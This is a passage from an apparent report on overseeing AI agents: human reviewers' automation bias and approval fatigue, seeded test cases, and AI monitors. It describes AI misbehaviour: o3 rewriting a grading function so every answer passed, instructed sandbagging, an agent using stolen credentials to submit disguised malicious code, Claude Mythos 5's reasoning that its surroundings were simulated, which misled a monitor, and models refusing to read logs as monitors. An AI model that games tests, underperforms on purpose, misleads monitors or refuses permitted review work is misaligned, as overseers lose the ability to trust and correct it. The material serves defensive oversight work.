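### Deference to automated advice

People also miss errors when a machine has already given an answer, because they tend to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) draw on a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey to warn that people rely too much on a summary they cannot verify.

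*EduPanel* (2026) measured how often experts caught errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors when the rating was off by four points, but only 29% when it was off by two. Noticing an error also rarely changed their own judgement. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

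In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, while hidden instructions or corrupted data caused their agents to mislead them. Only 8.6% noticed that anything was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. In some scenarios, technical experts did worse than other people because they trusted the agent's procedure and paid less attention to its content. The participants were there to finish a task and nobody had asked them to check the agent, so the result applies more to ordinary users than to reviewers.

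Having a log doesn't guarantee that people will find errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, ten ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, according to its log. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained two. A reviewer at the manufacturer could make the same mistake by trusting the sub-agent's "verified".

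### How users respond to approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has long asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to *approval fatigue*, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

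That figure doesn't show that users are inattentive. If one request in 200 is bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests, only slightly fewer than someone who approves them all without reading. Most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's separate study of customers' agents classified only 0.8% of their actions as irreversible. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they evidently don't approve everything, though a plan may give them more to disagree with than a routine command.

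Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

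This study is the best evidence so far that people miss dangerous actions in a stream of approvals, and the decline resembles the vigilance decrement. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Those who had seen 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case the decline partly reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic also used the study to justify a product change that lets an automated check make most of these decisions.

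Many users have stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users interrupt for many reasons, including that the agent is slow, and the data don't show whether they stop the actions that most need stopping.

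Review fails partly because users can't understand the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect, so a user who approved a routine-looking request to run a script also authorised whatever the script contained. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, and that a tool shouldn't treat it as a sign of trust.

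Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills that supervision requires, because people who rely on automation get less practice at the work and lose track of what the system is doing. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model may learn to write summaries that discourage scrutiny. The position paper contains no new measurements and draws on research into aviation and other automated work, as well as many personal accounts from programmers. The argument deserves serious attention, but nobody has yet followed agent reviewers for long enough to show that their skills decline.

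### Controlled studies of people supervising agents

In two other experiments, people approved or refused an agent's actions, and researchers had decided in advance which ones were bad. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. One group saw an ordinary approval prompt, and another also saw the user's instructions and the relevant earlier steps.

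| Study and condition | People | Bad actions among those shown | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1,053 | One in a session | 14% |
| Yan, a prompt for every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompts with linked evidence | 20 | 6 of 12 | 76% |

People did worst where bad actions were rarest, which is consistent with the prevalence effect. But the studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison proves little, and some of Yan's data counts against the prevalence explanation. In one condition, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself, so people saw only ten prompts, seven of them bad. They still approved 46% of the bad actions, compared with 40% among people who saw all 18 prompts.

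Inattention can't explain all of these errors. With an ordinary prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers often couldn't know that the file they were about to send contained data the user had said to keep private, because the evidence was in earlier steps that the prompt didn't show. In Yan's study, 88% of the people who saw every prompt allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would have been glad of it. The 14% in Anthropic's test is the most worrying figure in the table because the danger was visible in the commands themselves.

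Yan also tested standing rules. Before the day began, 35 people chose "always", "never" or "ask" for each of four kinds of agent action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the agent still needed their permission for most decisions. They approved 67% of the bad actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of bad actions they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who had no rules and decided on everything. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't confirm this because the rules determined which prompts people saw.

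Participants took about 11 minutes on average in Yan's study and about 20 in Hossain and colleagues' study, so most finished before the vigilance decrement usually sets in. Neither study shows how people would perform in the fourth hour of a shift.

### Code reviewers over seven months

A longer record comes from GitHub, where people review agent-written code before it becomes part of a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten such contributions between January and July 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth.

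The contributions stayed about the same size. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone. The paper therefore favours *habituation*, in which people check less because checking has become routine. But it doesn't measure the code's quality. Developers updated all four of the main agents that year, and if the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less.

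In a second analysis of the same reviewers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) confirmed the rise in approvals and then examined the wording of about 10,000 comments. Less careful checking might have made the comments vaguer or more repetitive, but four measures, including how often a comment mentioned specific code and how often it asked for a change, showed no steady decline. The two papers are compatible, since people can write fewer comments without writing worse ones. Where the trend in either approvals or wording helped to predict the other, approvals mostly changed first. A manager therefore probably can't spot a tired reviewer from the wording of their comments.

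This evidence is the closest to a triage reviewer's work, because the reviewers were experienced, read long and complicated material, and worked at their own pace for months. But it is also the evidence in which carelessness is hardest to tell from justified trust. The laboratory studies establish what people missed, but their tasks only partly resemble the job.

### Fewer alerts, breaks and second readers

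People respond less when they receive more alerts, so sending fewer seems the obvious remedy. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that referring more of an agent's actions to a reviewer who tires can make a system less safe. Suppose one system refers 50 actions a day, including 60% of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 80% of those. Together they stop 48% of the dangerous actions. Another system refers 500 actions a day, including 95% of the dangerous ones, but the hurried reviewer catches only 30% of those, so together they stop about 29%.

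The direct evidence for this is limited. Ancker and colleagues consider repeated alerts a promising target, but they didn't test what happens when a hospital removes them. Some earlier studies found that clinicians rejected a smaller share of alerts after hospitals discontinued irrelevant ones. Part of that improvement is automatic, because removing alerts that people always reject lowers the rejection rate even if nobody pays more attention to the rest. Yan's participants did no better with 10 prompts than with 18. Reviewing fewer runs still saves time, which the company can use to review the remaining ones.

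Breaks have better support, at least for simple watching tasks. Mackworth found that a half-hour break or even a telephone call could restore detection, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A company could reasonably limit approval shifts to about half an hour. Breaks might not help with habits that build up over months, as the code reviewers' habits may have. Yu and colleagues, who studied approval rates, and Mitchell and colleagues both recommend rotating reviewers between tasks to counter such habits, but neither group tested it.

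A second reader should catch some of what the first one misses. If each catches 70% of bad runs and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch:

1 − (1 − 0.7)² = 0.91, or 91%

A second reader helps less if the same text misleads both readers, as with two AI monitors. Detection did not improve when Wolfe and colleagues had two people search for rare targets together. Readers should therefore work separately, and the second shouldn't see the first one's verdict. Having two people read each run also takes twice the time. The three reviewers in the earlier example can read 50 flagged runs a day, 40 of them bad. At 70% recall, they find 28 of the bad runs. If two people read every run, the team gets through only 25, about 20 of them bad, and finds 18. Second readers are worth the extra time for large payments but not for the whole queue.

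Another common proposal is to require people to give a reason for their decision. Hospitals have tried this with clinicians who reject the most serious alerts, but only in single-site studies that showed it was feasible. A reviewer can also type "looks fine" without checking the case. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see the system's recommendation, which is harder to do by reflex. The manufacturer could apply this to held payments by hiding the new account number until the employee has entered the one the supplier gave over the telephone. Software would then compare the two. This leaves a useful record for an auditor, and it doesn't depend on the employee still being suspicious after 500 honest calls.

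Practice with simulated attacks is promising but unproven. In Li and colleagues' study, over 90% of the participants who recognised the risk reported becoming more cautious. Security warnings in the same study often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because they made it seem open about its risks. Effective warnings interrupted the task and made the claim easy to check.

### Seeding the queue with known failures

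A company can also slip runs with known failures into the review queue, as Anthropic's vendor did with its dangerous command. These *seeded cases* measure how much reviewers miss, and might help reviewers miss less by making failures more common in the queue.

The evidence for improvement is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, including slowing people down and adding more frequent targets of other kinds. Only inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback increased detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit from seeded targets, though it describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, by contrast, found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people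 screen each image.

Feedback may matter more than the extra cases. Mackworth's watchers also did better when they learned how they were performing, but reviewers seldom get this feedback in real work, since nobody tells them about a failure that everyone missed. Reviewing ten full transcripts before each shift would take two hours at 12 minutes each, so a company would have to use short excerpts. It should also expect more false alarms and leave time to deal with them.

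Seeding has a much stronger case as a measurement, because it lets the company estimate recall, which approval rates can't do. Suppose three of the 60 runs the team reviews each day are seeded. In a month of 20 working days, the reviewers see 60 seeded runs. If they catch 42, their recall is about 70%, with a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points in each direction. For one reviewer with 20 seeded runs, the margin is about 20 points, which is too wide to rank three reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors as a signal for a break or retraining, but they also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may use it to judge performance.

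The seeded runs have to look like ordinary work. The manufacturer could copy old runs, change the suppliers' names and alter one detail, such as the account number in the payment. If every seeded run contains a crude attack, reviewers will learn to spot them and the measured recall will be too high. The manufacturer should keep the list of seeded runs where reviewers can't see it, leave those runs out of its failure statistics, and make sure that approving one can't trigger a real payment. Even a well-made set measures recall only for the kinds of failure that someone thought to include.

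## Using AI models to read the records first

An AI monitor is a model that reads agents' records and flags or summarises them. It can read all 10,000 runs in a day, while three reviewers can read 60, and it doesn't get bored during a long shift as people do. But it makes mistakes, and it can repeat the same one in thousands of runs. The large AI laboratories therefore use monitors mainly to decide which runs people should read.

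### Four stages of review

A typical pipeline starts with a filter that needs little computing power and screens out runs that look harmless. A model then scores each remaining run against a *rubric*, a written description of what counts as a failure. For high-scoring runs, a model writes a summary that cites particular steps in the record. A person reads the summary and the cited steps, then decides what to do.

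| Stage | At the manufacturer | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Passes on every run that includes a payment | A run that only saves the intruder's account number as a note |
| Scoring | Asks whether the payee's account matches the supplier database | A failure the rubric doesn't mention, or evidence deep in a long run |
| Summary | "Paid a new account; the number came from an email (step 3)" | The telephone call that nobody made, if the summary covers only what happened |
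| Person | Opens step 3 and calls the bank | A real failure that looks like another false alarm |

These losses multiply. Suppose the filter passes on 95% of bad runs, the model flags 85% of those, the summary mentions the failure in 90% of the flagged ones, and the reviewer recognises 70% of the failures it mentions:

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.51, or 51%

About half of the bad runs go undetected, although no single stage looks especially weak. A company that tests only the scoring model would believe it was catching 85% of them.

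The filter's misses are the hardest to notice, because no later stage reviews the runs it excluded. Some filters search for words or tool names, and others are probes that read a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking* (gaming the score instead of doing the task) and probes that detect it in real time. A company that rents its model usually can't read the activations, so the provider would have to run the probes. A probe for reward hacking might not have flagged the castings payment, since the agent wasn't trying to game anything.

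Long records are harder for a model to score. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites work by Martin and Roger in which leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions followed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. A company can divide a long run into parts and have the model score each one, but related actions, such as an email and a payment, may then fall in different parts. So the model also needs to take notes on each part and read them together at the end.

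### METR's labelled transcripts

Measuring a monitor's recall requires transcripts in which people have already identified the failures. METR had begun using monitors to check its own tests of AI models but had no such collection, so it released MALT in October 2025. The dataset contains 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

METR was mainly looking for reward hacking and *sandbagging*, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. It searched existing runs for odd scores and words such as "cheating", and people reviewed each case of reward hacking before including it. METR found no natural sandbagging except in runs where a model gave up early, which may have had innocent causes. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hide its ability. Another model then removed any mention of those instructions from the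 reasoning text, because a monitor could have recognised the runs from those mentions alone.

| Kind of run | Number | Checked by people? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, unprompted | 103 | Yes |
| Giving up early, unprompted | 32 | Yes |
| Other unprompted behaviour, such as hardcoded answers | 49 | Yes |
| Misbehaviour on instruction | 1,505 | Yes |
| Harmless | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | No |

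Some runs have more than one label, so the rows add up to slightly more than the total. METR estimates that about 6% of the labels in the last row are wrong, which would be nearly 500 runs. It tested monitors only on the runs that people had checked.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs. METR also found that the best monitor scored a randomly chosen run with reward hacking higher than a randomly chosen harmless run 96% of the time. For sandbagging, the figure was 91%.

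Reasoning text helped monitors much more in detecting sandbagging than in detecting reward hacking, where it made very little difference. METR suspects this is because reward hacking leaves evidence in the agent's output. In one run, a model had to speed up a program that trains another model, and it submitted the untrained model as the result, which a monitor can see in the code. When a model sandbags, its deliberate mistake may look the same in the code as an honest one, so only the reasoning text might distinguish them.

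These results probably overstate how well the same monitors would do at a company. About 90% of the bad runs that people checked came from models following instructions to misbehave, and METR acknowledges that many of these were obvious. The dataset contains no severe natural sandbagging, and some sandbagging may leave no evidence in a transcript. More than 60% of the checked runs were bad, so the share of correct flags in the test is a poor predictor of the share in a queue where failures are rare. METR considers a good result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

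### The same test with newer models

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's test with two of the original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

In one of the easy cases, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system that solved programming problems. It found that it shared some code with the grader and changed the grading function so that every answer passed. All five monitors labelled this run the same way people had, but they missed other, less obvious cases.

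Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to read the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but they used METR's wording to keep the results comparable. A company that switches its monitor to a new model could have the same problem without noticing if its software treats a missing score as a low one. The software should record each refusal or unreadable answer as "not reviewed", and another model or a person should read the run.

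Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every failure, the more false alarms they got. A 5% false-positive rate produces 50,000 false alarms in a million good runs. They conclude that the AI monitors can't feasibly be used to catch nearly every failure, but are extremely useful for estimating how common failures are.

The second half of that conclusion needs some care, because the estimate has to allow for false alarms. If *p* is the share of runs that the monitor flags, *r* its recall and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of bad runs is:

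*b* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The earlier monitor flagged 670 of 10,000 runs, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so the formula estimates the share of bad runs as 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. But if the company measured the false-positive rate on 1,000 labelled good runs, roughly as many as MALT contains, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.6% to 6.4%, and the share of bad runs could be from 0.4% to 3.6%.

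The company can narrow this range by having people read some of the flagged runs. If they read 100 at random and 27 are bad, about 180 of the 670 flags are correct. Allowing for the 10% of bad runs that the monitor misses, the estimate is again 2%, but the range is now about 1.4% to 2.7%. So monitors are useful for estimating rates, but mostly when people also review some of the runs. For failures that occur once in 10,000 runs, people would need to read far more, even with this method.

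Developers also use flags to compare models. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the false-positive rate was the same for both, Astra's real rate was less than half of Sol's. With invented figures, flag rates of 2% for Astra and 4% for Sol and a false-positive rate of 1% would mean that the monitor caught misbehaviour in about 1% and 3% of runs, so Astra's rate would be a third of Sol's. But if the monitor recognised a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour, the real difference could be smaller than the difference in flags. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

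### Telling cheating from honest failure

Reviewers also need to know whether an agent that reported false success cheated or made a mistake, because the remedies differ. Kezendirane built a small test of this in which an agent had to match orders with delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. One agent could match half the orders correctly, get the rest wrong and still score 100%. Another could match half correctly and remove the rest from the list. Both would have the same score and the same real progress, but only the second would have manipulated the score.

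Software labeled each run by replaying it, reversing the suspected manipulation and checking whether the score fell. This method is more reliable than asking people to judge intent, although Kezendirane notes that it can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion. The main study had 60 runs by a small Llama agent, including 14 attempts to exploit the score and 35 honest failures.

| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
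|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, told to look for two specific actions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 8B, told to look for any unearned rise in the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, same prompt as the row above | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the small model's prompt reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other. The more capable model did better on the two kinds of error combined, but the test had only 14 exploit attempts, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The fixed rules caught every attempt because they looked for exactly the two actions that counted as known exploits.

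Kezendirane then tried an exploit that neither the rules nor the prompts described, in which the agent raised its score by completing orders that weren't part of the task. Gemini usually described what the agent had done correctly, but it flagged none of the first 5 runs and none of 25 more. The small Llama model flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest runs that looked similar, but all of its explanations described events that hadn't happened. When the model received extra structured evidence, it also flagged 15 of the honest runs.

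The agents and tasks were much simpler than a company's, but the results suggest that fixed rules should cover the failures a company can define, such as a payment to an account that isn't in the supplier database, and models should look for the rest. The company should save the models' descriptions as well as their scores, because a person searching Gemini's descriptions could have found the new exploit.

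Kezendirane also cites work by Advani on agents that claim success when the outside system shows otherwise. On one set of tasks, AI judges did only slightly better than chance at ranking such runs. They relied on signs such as a confident closing message and gave too little weight to what had changed in the outside system. A judge that did the same would very likely have passed the castings payment.

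### AI agents as investigators

An investigator who has to explain an incident has a much broader task than a monitor that scores a run. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had about 1,300 transcripts, many several million tokens long. Reading 2 million tokens at an ordinary speed takes roughly 100 hours, so one person would have needed decades to read everything. METR instead gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often directed large groups of sub-agents.

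The investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the agents could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to understand, and it often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked as much as they could, but the excerpts made little sense without a lot of context, so they had to rely substantially on the agents' conclusions.

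The investigators took a long time to find some of the errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The software that sorted the agents' messages by topic had so much trouble distinguishing two kinds of cheating that the investigators combined them into one category. That was a good solution, because the sorting wasn't accurate enough for the chart to show them separately.

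More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, and described it as something harmless. The analysis didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change and, for all the agent knew, the code's owner might have too.

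The investigators saw no evidence that either analysis agent had deliberately misled them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the agents involved in the incident, so it was partly reviewing its own conduct. The investigators also couldn't rerun the main model to test the explanations, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident.

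Better prompts helped somewhat, but METR believes that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Both statements seem right, and they suggest using agents to find relevant passages and having people write the conclusions. For an incident at the manufacturer, an investigator could first ask an agent to list every step that mentions the account ending 4471, since that list is easy to check, and then ask why the agent under investigation paid into the account.

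### Reasoning text that misleads a monitor

Anthropic found the same weakness in a monitor when it tested whether its existing systems would have caught the attacks by Claude models on real organisations. One of these systems reviews transcripts afterwards, first with Claude Opus 4.8 and then with a second filter. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also to catch unusually reckless acts.

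In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as a reason to consider the actions permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning text and kept the instructions, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Another of the incidents, however, suggests that monitors should sometimes see reasoning text. The monitor flagged the run by an internal research model largely because the model had noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. The monitor didn't flag the tool calls or their results, perhaps because they didn't clearly show that anyone had been harmed. METR's results on sandbagging also favour keeping the reasoning text.

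It is probably best to have the monitor read each run twice, once with the reasoning text and once without, and escalate the run if either reading raises a flag. This roughly doubles the computation. If each reading has a false-positive rate of 5%, the combined rate could be from 5% to 10%. A large difference between the two scores also shows the reviewer that the verdict depends on the agent's own account. At the manufacturer, the monitor might accept the sentence "Purchasing has confirmed the new account" on the first reading, but on the second it would find no record of a confirmation.

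The monitor's instructions also affect what it catches. Anthropic tested the automated check that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code against the same incidents. The check would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked unusually like an ordinary security exercise, which the check had instructions to allow. An exception that prevents false alarms can therefore also allow a real incident, so whoever adds one should first test the monitor on known failures of that kind.

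### Monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed their work only after each session had ended. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the monitor was a version of GPT-5.4 that examined the agents' tool use and reasoning text and sent suspicious cases to people. Reviewing sessions afterwards can reveal patterns of misbehaviour, but it can't stop an action while it is happening.

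By July, OpenAI had learned that reading individual steps wasn't enough either. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model that worked on tasks for long periods failed in ways the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access to the model and added *trajectory-level monitoring*, which assesses a run as a whole, before restoring limited access. A series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable, as in the castings payment.

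A monitor can only catch problems in the runs it covers. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor, had it been running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. Henry reasonably concludes that the incident doesn't show that monitoring fails. OpenAI's claim doesn't establish that monitoring works, though, because OpenAI was assessing its own system after it knew what to look for.

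OpenAI wrote on 29 October 2026 that the layered system described earlier is meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to find weaknesses. It considers it a separate problem to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do.

Anthropic had a similar gap in coverage. It monitored some high-risk tests of its models as they ran, but for most tests it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its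 after-the-fact transcript review to nearly all its internal use of agents.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to monitor reasoning text, actions and network traffic continuously, and to tell the monitor what the exercise permits. Giving the monitor the relevant rules would help in many companies too, because a monitor that hasn't been given the manufacturer's rule about telephone confirmations can't be expected to check for those confirmations.

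Human reviewers have also made mistakes. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, which can teach models to cheat, but some reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A company could also have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed flags.

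All of these systems look mainly for problems that somebody has already described. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes having a reasoning model study how users respond, to detect and diagnose failures that nobody anticipated. The supplier's call to the manufacturer was one such response. If the company stores complaints with the identifiers of the runs they concern, a model can search the complaints for failures that its rubric should have covered.

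### Checking a monitor

A company shouldn't rely on a monitor's published accuracy, because its own agents, tasks and failures will be different. It can measure the monitor's accuracy on its own runs in several ways, each of which reveals errors the others may miss.

To test the monitor, two people label the same runs without seeing its verdicts or each other's labels. People who see a verdict tend to agree with it (automation bias), which would make the monitor look more accurate than it is. If the two people disagree, the rubric may be too unclear for a monitor to apply consistently. If the monitor flags 85 of 100 runs labelled bad, its recall is 85%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The company should reserve some labelled runs for the final test and not use them to improve the monitor's prompt, because a prompt adjusted to fit particular runs will do unusually well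 on them.

**Seeded cases.** A seeded case is a copy of an old run with one planted failure. Seeded cases can test monitors as well as people, and a monitor can read thousands of them without taking up reviewers' time. They should enter at the filter, so that the test covers the whole pipeline, and the failures should appear at different points in both short and long runs. Kezendirane's results are a good reason to include honest mistakes that resemble the failure. A monitor that flags every run with a new account number would catch all the planted fraud but would also flag every supplier that had really changed banks.

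**A random sample of unflagged runs** can reveal failures that nobody thought to plant as seeded cases. In the example with 10,000 runs a day, the monitor flags 670 runs, of which 180 are bad, and leaves 9,330 unflagged. Suppose reviewers read 300 of the unflagged runs and find no failures. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 1% of the unflagged runs could still be bad, or 93 a day. The monitor's recall could then be as low as 180 / (180 + 93), or 66%. That is a weak guarantee for 300 reviews, but it doesn't depend on guessing what failures look like. The sample must include runs that the filter set aside.

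**A different model as second reader.** METR's second analysis agent ran on the same model as the first and was even more lenient. A model from another developer is more likely to make different mistakes, though the company should check this on its labelled runs. As with human readers, a second monitor helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each monitor misses 15 of 100 bad runs and ten of those are the same, the second catches only five that the first missed. Hall and Thompson are beginning to study whether models judge other models from the same developer too favourably. Until they have results, a company whose agent and monitor come from the same developer should have another developer's model read at least a sample of the records.

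Every factual statement in a summary should link to the step that supports it, using the run's trace and span identifiers. Software can then check that the step exists and contains any quoted words, which would expose some invented findings before a person reads them. It can't check whether the summary describes the step correctly. In each of Kezendirane's first five runs with the unfamiliar exploit, the small monitor cited the right step but misdescribed it. If a summary of the castings payment said that the sub-agent had verified the payee, the link should open the sub-agent's comparison of quantities and prices, where a reviewer could see that it had never checked the account number.

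The company should repeat these tests whenever the monitor's model, its prompt or the agents change. A provider may update a rented model without much notice, so the company should also send a small set of labelled runs through the pipeline every day, like the test probes described earlier.

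## Laying out a run so that a reviewer can check it

When a monitor flags a run, a person has to check it. Reviewers start with a claim ("the invoice is verified") or an effect (a missing €48,200) and look for the steps that led to it. They rarely read the run from top to bottom. A transcript is in chronological order, so the step they need may be hundreds of steps above the one where they started. Provenance links let software trace a result backwards, but the reviewer still needs a screen that uses them.

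Many people stop reading when a transcript is long. Several of the practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped the agent's reasoning text because there was too much of it. One felt that following it closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking.

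### From a claim back to its evidence

LEDGER, which Kim and colleagues described in August 2026, arranges a run around the reviewer's questions. It works alongside a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex, in the prototype) and turns each session into a graph with three layers.

The lowest layer consists of *trace records*, which are the session's messages, tool calls, results and times. A program extracts them from the transcript by fixed rules, keeps an unchanged copy of the original, and notes any rows it didn't recognise. *Evidence nodes* group these records into units that a person can inspect, such as a command and its output. Some evidence nodes represent *artifacts*, objects that remain after the action, such as a changed file or a plot. *Workflow nodes* group evidence nodes into phases, such as planning, inspecting or validating.

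Six types of link connect the nodes. In the purchasing case, they might look like this:

| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | Sets the context for later work | The clerk's request → the payment |
| Uses | Takes something as input | The sub-agent's comparison → the invoice |
| Produces | Creates or changes something | `send_payment` → the bank transfer |
| Informs | Shapes a later step | The email → the decision to pay the new account |
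| Checked by | Connects a result to its test | The invoice's prices → the sub-agent's comparison |
| Supports | Justifies a claim | The comparison → "verified" |

Only the trace records are captured. The upper two layers are a model's interpretation, since the model groups the records, describes what each phase was for and chooses the links. In a correct graph of the purchasing run, the invoice's prices would have a "checked by" link and the account number would have none, which a reviewer could notice quickly. But if the model misread "verified" as the purchasing agent did, it would also link the account number to the sub-agent's comparison. The graph would then repeat the agent's mistake in a more convincing form. Kim and colleagues treat the graph as an aid to review, not a source of truth. Their dashboard also shows how the model built the graph, which helps a reviewer distinguish the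 agent's errors from the tracer's.

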